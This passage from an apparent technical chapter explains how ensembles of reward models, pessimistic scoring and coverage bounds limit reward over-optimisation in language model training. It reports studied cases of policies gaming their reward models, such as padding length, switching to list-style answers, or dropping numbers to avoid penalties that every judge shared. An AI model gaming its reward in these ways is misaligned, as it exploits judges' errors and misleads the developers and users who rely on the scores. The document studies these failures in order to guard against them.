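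| Response B | 2.1, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.68 |

Response A has the higher mean because one model scores it much higher than the others do. Response B wins under both cautious rules, but A wins again if the penalty $\lambda$ is below about 0.31.

The result also depends on the scale of the scores, since variance is in squared units. If all ten scores were half as large, A would get 0.875 and B 0.845, and A would win with the same $\lambda$. A penalty based on the standard deviation would not have this problem.

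### Confidence bounds and imitations

None of the three rules is a lower confidence bound, which must hold with a stated probability. The mean does not account for uncertainty, and the other two only resemble lower bounds.

The lowest of five reward models' scores would be a lower bound on a response's true quality only under strong assumptions. If each model is equally likely to overrate or underrate a response, and their errors are independent, all five overrate it one time in 32, so the lowest score is below the true quality 97% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, all five overrate the response about 20% of the time. Even with independent errors, all five models would overrate about 31 of 1,000 candidates, and a search for the highest score favours those candidates.

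The penalised score comes with no stated probability that the true reward lies above it, because developers choose $\lambda$ by trial. A standard confidence interval for the mean score would not supply that probability either. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same data from the same pretrained model, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. Training thousands more models this way would give a very precise estimate of their average score, but that average could still be wrong.

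Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a true lower bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. From the comparisons, they calculate a set of possible weights that contains the true ones with a stated probability. They then score each policy (a way of choosing responses) by the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set would give it:

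$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top \bar\phi_\pi - f\,\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \bar\phi_\pi}$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average of the features of the policy's responses, measured from a reference point, and $\hat\theta$ holds the estimated weights. $\Sigma$ measures how much the features varied between the responses that people compared, with a small constant added if it is not invertible. The factor $f$ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The penalty is large for responses whose features varied little between the compared responses.

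Suppose one style of answer wins 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons with a reference answer, and a second style wins 20 of 30. The second style has a higher estimated Bradley–Terry score, at 0.69 compared with 0.41 for the first. But its approximate 95% lower bound is only 0.06, compared with 0.37 for the first, so a cautious developer would choose the first. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a case with four possible responses, choosing the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average however large the number of comparisons $n$ is, while the loss from the cautious choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

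The calculation does not carry over directly to a large neural network, whose features also change during training. Zhu and colleagues mention several approximations, including a penalty for moving away from the starting model. An ensemble is another practical substitute, but it does not guarantee that the lower bound holds with the stated probability.

### Five reward models against one

Coste and colleagues used the gold reward model design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble contained five proxies. Because human annotators often disagree, they also repeated the experiments with 25% of the training labels reversed. They ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, and reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps.

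With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-N, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when responses were chosen by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were chosen by its worst-case or penalised score. The fall cannot have been large at 12,500 candidates, because responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the penalised score. These similar win rates also show that most of the benefit came from averaging.

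The cautious rules made more difference in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and the largest proxies, models trained on the ensemble's mean score beat those trained on a single proxy 56.2% of the time, and models trained on the penalised score did so 63.1% of the time. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, stopping over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, which did reduce performance.

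The reason seems to be that training on the mean moved the outputs towards responses on which the models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% under a penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$.

Held-out accuracy would not have reliably identified a single robust proxy to use in place of an ensemble. In one group of five proxies, the one with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were.

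The simulation may also make ensembles look more effective than they would be with real annotation, because it reverses labels at random, whereas people's mistakes often favour particular kinds of response. In one example, models were asked for the airport closest to Seattle. A model trained on a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Models trained with the cautious rules wrote better answers but still got the distance wrong. One put the airport 43 miles away and another put it 70 miles east of the city, when it is actually under 20 miles away.

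### Different pretraining, different mistakes

If the members of an ensemble start from the same pretrained model, they may inherit the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this at Google by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, with different random seeds. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. They built some ensembles from models with different pretraining and others from models that differed only in fine-tuning.

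Reward models of the same size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but made different choices during optimisation. For summaries of Reddit posts, two of the largest models with different pretraining chose the same summary from 16 candidates only 40% of the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed 57% of the time.

Pretraining matters when choosing a second reward model as a held-out judge. When one of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. A held-out judge with the same pretraining would therefore have revealed less than half of the overrating that one with different pretraining revealed.

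The next table shows how often summaries chosen from 64 candidates beat those of the starting model, according to a larger reward model. Summaries chosen using a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average.

| How the five scores were combined | Different pretraining | Same pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% |
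| Lowest | 88.3% | 86.8% |

Pretraining the reward models differently improved the result under every rule. Penalising disagreement did not consistently help, though it raised the result from 72.1% to 73.1% with the smallest reward models. This fits the best-of-N results of Coste and colleagues, where most of the gain also came from averaging.

Taking the lowest score or the median also requires a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. If one model scores two answers 12 and 10 while another scores them 1 and 2, the second model gives the lowest score for both answers, so the first has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

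One reinforcement learning experiment on summarisation, using 770-million-parameter reward models, reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01. The average score from a larger reward model rose from 1.85 to 2.04 when the policy was optimised against the mean of reward models with different pretraining. The score fell from 1.66 to 1.56 with an ensemble that shared the same pretraining, and from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model. Different pretraining had postponed over-optimisation, but with the smallest reward models the score fell in all three cases.

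Even the diverse ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which reduced the chances for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

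Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well only near the responses they were trained on. Optimisation can move outputs to a region where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The choice of evaluator also affected how much over-optimisation was detected. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Scores from PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, showed more over-optimisation in the same runs.

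### The coverage condition

Caution helps a developer find good responses only if the data provide some evidence about them. Zhu and colleagues bound how much worse the cautious policy can be than the best policy, or than any other policy chosen for comparison. The bound is larger when the data provide little information about the features of that other policy's responses. A cautious choice therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, but may miss a better one that they do not cover.

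Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by how often the starting model $\pi_0$ produces the responses of a better policy $\pi^*$:

$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If the better policy always gives one answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that every method of selection faces cases in which it does worse than the better policy by at least

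$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the unavoidable loss is 0.125. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 can include an error of 0.5 on an answer that appears 1% of the time, because $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.05^2$.

Best-of-N can make an overrated answer up to $N$ times as likely. Changing $N$ affects both parts of the upper bound on its loss. One part falls roughly as $C/N$, because more candidates include more good answers, and the other grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, because they also include more overrated ones.

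Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives a response with score $r$ the weight

$$w = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r - c}{\gamma}\right)$$

and returns responses at random in proportion to these weights. The cutoff $c$ makes the average weight equal to 1, and a larger $\gamma$ means more caution. Take five equally common responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.65, and the method returns the top response 70% of the time and the next one 30% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it returns the top response only 36% of the time. Best-of-N with many candidates would return it almost always.

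The weight limits how much more likely any response can become, however many candidates the developer generates. On GSM8K, best-of-$N$ accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the cautious method's accuracy did not fall. The best value of $\gamma$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers seldom know, so they have to tune $\gamma$ against a source of truth.

This method needs only one reward model because it judges risk by how rare a response is, rather than by how much several models disagree about it. It can therefore limit the damage from an error that every available judge makes, if the error affects rare responses. It offers much less protection if the judge overrates a common feature, such as length.

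### What averaging leaves behind

Strong optimisation turns a small difference in score into a large difference in probability. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal solution under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and then rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by 1 point multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If only one of five models makes this error, the mean overrates the response by 0.2 points and the factor is 7.4. If all five make it, the factor is still 22,000. The paper also proves that optimising against an ensemble approaches the ideal result as the ensemble grows, if the models' errors average out to zero, which shared errors do not.

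Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure what remains. Put the scores of $J$ judges on a common scale, and let their errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$. The error of the mean score then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of judges, from the formula that reduced nine language models to 2.2 votes. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5. Adding more judges with that correlation could never bring the number above $1/0.6$, or about 1.7.

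If the judges have no separate biases for whole prompts, their average disagreement (the variance of their scores for one response) is

$$E[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$. Each judge's error therefore has one part that stays in the mean and another that shows up as disagreement. For five judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left in the mean | Average disagreement | Effective number of judges |
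|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the judges become more alike, their mean score becomes less reliable, but their scores also differ less. A penalty on disagreement is therefore smallest when the mean most needs correcting.

### The effect of searching harder

Afrin and Shihab then ask how much a search can exploit the error left in the mean. Suppose it chooses the best of $K$ candidates by mean score, and the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Apart from any constant bias for the prompt, the chosen response is overrated on average by at most

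$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The bound holds because the chosen response's error cannot exceed the largest of the $K$ errors. On average, the quality lost by missing the best candidate is at most twice this bound, because the judges may both overrate the chosen response and underrate the best one.

With $v = 0.68$, the bound is 2.2 for 32 candidates and 3.1 for 1,000. A single judge with $v = 1$ has a bound of 2.6 for 32 candidates. With five judges that have a correlation of 0.6, a developer could search about 160 candidates before the bound reached 2.6. With five independent judges, the developer could search about 34 million. For a long search, reducing the correlation between judges helps far more than adding similar ones.

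These are upper limits, and the actual values can be much lower. In 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, the average quality lost was never more than 12% of its bound. The bounds also hold for a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if, given all the information the search has gathered, the errors still average zero and their tails stay within the same limit. Repeated training against the same judges can break that condition by moving outputs towards whatever those judges overrate.

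### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose five judges all give a long answer 9 and a short answer 7. The long answer may really be two points better, or both answers may deserve 7 and every judge adds two points for length. Either way, the scores are the same and the disagreement between judges is zero.

Afrin and Shihab turn this into a general proof. Write a judge's score as quality plus error, $r = q + e$. For any function $h$ of the response that averages zero,

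$$r = (q + h) + (e - h)$$

so an error shared by all the judges can always pass for quality. No calculation that uses only their scores can separate the two. This applies to the mean, the lowest score and every penalty on disagreement. A developer needs either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the judges make mistakes.

Outside evidence is usually noisy too. If a developer subtracts one noisy measure of quality from the judges' scores, its noise enters every judge's apparent error and looks exactly like an error they share. Two measures, $\tilde q_1$ and $\tilde q_2$, can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors:

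$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar r - \tilde q_1,\ \bar r - \tilde q_2) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar e)$$

where $\bar r$ is the judges' mean score. The noise in one measure has no tendency to match the noise in the other, so it cancels on average. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, one noisy measure gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

The independence condition is hard to meet. If the judges and both quality measures overrate long answers by the same amount, the subtraction removes that error and the audit will not detect it. Using models from different families does not guarantee independence. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as quality measures, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor measure of quality on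 the open-ended prompts.

### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab used five reward models from three families as judges in their main audits. In one audit, four of these judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidates per prompt from two small language models, moving from one judge to four reduced overrating by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%. Another learned reward model supplied the reference scores, so these figures include its errors.

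A second audit used answer keys for GSM8K problems. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for 44 of them. Selecting answers by the mean score of all five judges gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Selecting by the lowest score gave 13, as did the penalised score, and the best single judge, selected on separate data, gave 9. The one-problem difference between the mean and the two more cautious scores is not evidence that caution helped. The full ensemble outperformed the five single judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

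Afrin and Shihab also calculated a true confidence bound on the loss for these problems, using the answer key as one quality measure and a Llama-based reward model as the other. The bound includes an allowance for uncertainty in the estimated error variance. The estimate was typically about 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of responses the allowance was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of judges, rules and numbers of candidates, the bound was at least as high as the largest loss the scale permits. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

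### When to trust the penalty

Response B had a penalised score of 1.68. The next table compares B with three possible rivals, again with $\lambda = 0.5$. We assume that B's true quality is 1.7.

| Scores of the rival | Its true quality | Mean | Penalised | Choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | B, correctly |
| 0.0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | B, wrongly |
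| 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | The rival, wrongly |

In the first row, one model overrates the response, and the penalty prevents the search from exploiting that error. This is most likely when the models make different mistakes, for example because their pretraining differed, and when the outputs are still similar to the ones people compared. The results for reinforcement learning with noisy labels are the best evidence that a penalty can help in these conditions.

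The second row is a good answer that one model wrongly scores low, such as a correct proof by an unusual method. The variance is the same as in the first row, so the penalty is also the same. The median does distinguish the two cases, at 1.5 in the first row and 2.5 in the second, but it fails when most of the models are wrong. Good answers are more likely to be rejected this way where training data are scarce, for instance in a less common language. The developer can have people label some of the responses the models disagree on and add these labels to the training data.

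In the third row, all the models make the same mistake, so the penalty is zero and the overrated response looks safe. The same thing would happen to the help-desk company if it trained five reward models on ratings from people who favour long answers. If each model added about a point for the extra length, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between models, the penalised gain would be 0.98 points, even though customers found the answers no better. A formal bound like that of Zhu and colleagues would not help, because it would bound the raters' preference, which includes the bias.

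Labelling only the responses the models disagree on would miss this error. The company also needs labels from outside the rater pool, such as customers' reports of whether their problem was solved, for answers that all five models score highly. Simple counts can also help. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, a pattern-matching program detected the rise in list-style answers that the whole ensemble had rewarded.
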